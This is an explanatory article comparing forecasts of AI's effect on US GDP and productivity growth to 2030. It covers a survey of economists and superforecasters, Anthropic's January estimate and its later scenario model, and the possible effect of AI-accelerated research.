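Karger and colleagues collected nine forecasts of average GDP growth from 2025 to 2029, including those of the Federal Reserve, the International Monetary Fund and Goldman Sachs. Eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, was 2.8%.

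These official numbers are not based on the AI models of late 2026. The Congressional Budget Office, for instance, used economic data available on 3 December 2025.

### What economists and other forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Respondents forecast how they expected the economy to develop, then made separate forecasts assuming slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do the work of any freelance software engineer, paralegal or customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory.

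The table gives each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth. Karger and colleagues combine the AI company staff and the policy researchers into one group, "AI experts".

| Group | Expected, 2025–2029 | Rapid AI progress, 2025–2029 | Expected, 2045–2049 | Rapid AI progress, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
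| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups' forecasts differ much less than one might expect, at least until 2030. Individual forecasters were less certain than the medians suggest. For the rapid case up to 2029, the median economist gave a 10% chance of growth below 1.2% and a 10% chance of growth above 5.5%.

GDP growth is a poor basis for comparing the survey with Anthropic's estimates, because economists also expect fewer people to work if AI advances rapidly. In that case, they forecast that labor force participation would fall from 62.6% to about 59% by 2030, so output per worker would grow faster than the GDP figures suggest.

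Comparing TFP growth avoids this problem. The median economist expects TFP to grow 1.2% a year up to 2030, or 2.0% with rapid AI progress. Adding the TFP equivalent of Anthropic's baseline to the recent average of 0.97% gives about 2.0%, matching the economists' rapid-progress forecast. The success-adjusted estimates give 1.6% to 1.7%, about halfway between the economists' two forecasts.

Anthropic's original figure for late-2025 models was as high as economists expected from AI that outperforms people at most work. The main reason is probably that economists expected slow adoption. Respondents were told that the survey's scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties might delay its use. When economists explained their modest forecasts, they most often cited slow and uneven adoption, with electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents.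 They also mentioned aging populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

The survey defined a capability as achieved only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Respondents therefore didn't have to lower their estimates for the rapid case to account for frequent failures, whereas Anthropic had to adjust for failures in its conversations.

Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about the long run mostly because they have different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Better benchmark results alone would therefore leave much of this disagreement unresolved.

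The survey has two weaknesses. Only about 3% of the experts invited completed it, although weighting the economists' answers to match those invited made little difference. Its forecasts of AI progress, collected from October 2025 to February 2026, also already look cautious. On average, economists gave a 39% chance to the slow case, in which AI in 2030 can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had passed 41% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, where the median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours. The index covers many kinds of work besides software, so the comparison is inexact, but AI appears to be close to the slow case years early.

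### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report doesn't recalculate the January figure, and the page for the series was last updated on 26 June. In September, Korinek and colleagues at Anthropic instead built a model that includes adoption, unemployment and the supply of capital, and ran it under three sets of assumptions.

The core of the model resembles the January formula, with an added term for adoption:

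Gain in TFP ≈ labor's share of income × share of work AI can affect × share of that work done with AI × logarithm of the productivity gain on it

The substantial scenario for 2030 gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. The last factor, 0.45, is the natural logarithm of 1.57, because in this scenario people or machines produce 1.57 times as much on the tasks where they use AI.

| Assumption or result for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
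|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity on that work, compared with no AI | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| Share of AI use in which AI does the task alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

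Without AI, GDP in the model grows by 2% a year. All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with AI able to affect 14% of work and people using it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work.

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults what they expected from AI and fed their answers into the model. The median result was GDP 8.6% higher by 2030, close to the substantial scenario's 8.3%. Anthropic rounds this result up to 10% on its web page, which readers could mistake for the substantial scenario's figure.

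If the gains in Anthropic's January calculation had started in mid-2026 and arrived evenly, they would reach about 3.6% by the start of 2030 for the API estimate and 4.3% for Claude.ai, compared with 6.5% for the baseline. All three lie between the modest and substantial scenarios.

In the substantial scenario, GDP rises by 8.3%, but TFP rises by only 3.1%, compared with the roughly 3.8% that the baseline implies over the same period. GDP rises more because AI does three-quarters of its tasks without a worker. Companies buy more computers to do that work, the capital stock grows by 13.8%, and many of the displaced workers take other jobs. The January formula doesn't distinguish between helping a worker and replacing one.

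### How the scenarios treat failure

Korinek and colleagues' model uses smaller productivity gains per task, drawn from field trials and companies at the forefront of AI use. The logarithm of the gain starts at 0.30 to 0.45, about a quarter of the 1.6 that the November study estimated from Claude conversations. Like Acemoglu's data, these gains already reflect failures, so the model needs no success rate to discount them further.

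This is a much larger reduction than January's. Multiplying 1.6 by Claude.ai's 67% success rate leaves about 1.1, more than twice the highest starting value in the scenarios. With gains of 0.30 to 0.45 and everything else unchanged, Anthropic's January formula would give 0.3 to 0.5 points a year, at most half of the success-adjusted estimates.

McCrory worked on the November study, the January report and the scenarios, so the smaller gains did not come from an outside critic. They also fit the survey of US workers, in which the savings AI users reported implied nearly 0.6 points a year if everyone saved as much. For a forecast that starts from current AI use, the September inputs are a better guide to the gain per task than January's discounted conversations.

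The scenarios also assume from the start that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of 0.5. In January, Anthropic used that value in a variation on its main estimate.

### What better models can add

Appel and colleagues expect AI to become more reliable on long tasks, and suggest its success rates may rise and the range of tasks it can help with may widen. Higher success rates alone could at most reverse the January cut, since perfect reliability would only restore the earlier estimate.

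The table shows how each change affects the estimate, starting from the Claude.ai average. For simplicity, it assumes that AI speeds up every affected task fivefold.

| Change | Points a year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| Success rate rises from 67% to 90% | 1.6 |
| Success rate rises from 67% to 100% | 1.8 |
| Speedup doubles from 5 to 10 | 1.7 |
| AI helps with twice as much work | 2.4 |
| 90% success, a speedup of 10 and twice as much work | 4.6 |

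Doubling the amount of work that AI helps with adds twice as much as eliminating every failure. If bottlenecks are as severe as in Anthropic's cautious case, perfect reliability would add only 0.1 points.

In practice, the three inputs don't change independently. A more reliable model needs less checking, so its speedup rises too. People also start giving it work they used to do themselves. A law firm that trusts AI with routine contracts might let it draft a merger agreement once it makes fewer mistakes. This would count in the formula as more work covered.

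Progress since November 2025 on the Remote Labor Index and in METR's time horizons looks more like an expansion in the tasks AI can do than a simple rise in reliability. Few people would have given a chatbot a two-day freelance project in 2025, so an AI that can do one adds to the estimate mainly by bringing in new tasks.

This is good evidence that the January estimate is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but weaker evidence about how much faster people will work. Every task still takes some human time, which limits the speedup. If a person needs 6 minutes to explain a one-hour job and read the result, the speedup can't exceed 10 times, even if the AI finishes instantly.

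Anthropic's own staff have reached this limit. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Individual employees produced more as they adopted new tools, and the company wrote more code per person and closed more sales per representative. But human attention limited what the agents' extra hours could add. If other companies reach the same limit, better models will raise productivity mostly by needing less supervision.

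Better models can therefore undo the cut, and probably already have for some kinds of work. Whether that raises economic growth within the decade depends more on adoption, since a firm that doesn't use AI gains nothing from a more reliable model.

### AI-driven research

The January formula also leaves out faster scientific and technical research, which could be AI's largest contribution. Faster research would raise productivity throughout the economy, including in jobs where nobody uses AI.

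Korinek and colleagues include research in their scenarios but find only a small effect by 2030. In their model, research spending is a fixed share of GDP, so AI increases research only by making the economy larger. If GDP is 5% higher, TFP growth rises from 1.00% to at most 1.05% a year. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would be without AI.

They call these effects a likely lower bound. Their model assumes how much AI improves in each scenario and has no feedback loop in which AI helps researchers build better AI. Anthropic acknowledges that more than one economist who reviewed the model thought it might underestimate how much AI could accelerate technological progress.

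If AI immediately doubled the effective amount of research, the stock of ideas in the model would at first grow by 3.3% a year instead of 1.67%, then more slowly as new ideas became harder to find. After ten years, output per worker would be about 12% higher than without the doubling, an average of 1.1 percentage points of extra growth a year. That is about as much as Anthropic's success-adjusted estimates for all other uses of AI combined.

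A doubling across all research would be hard to achieve so quickly. AI can already speed up work done on a computer, but a drug trial still has to wait for patients to respond, and new materials need testing in a laboratory. By the same equations, a 10% increase in research would add less than 0.2 points a year over the decade. The case for growth well above 1.8 points therefore depends on AI speeding up physical experiments as well as analysis, or on finding ways to do without the experiments.
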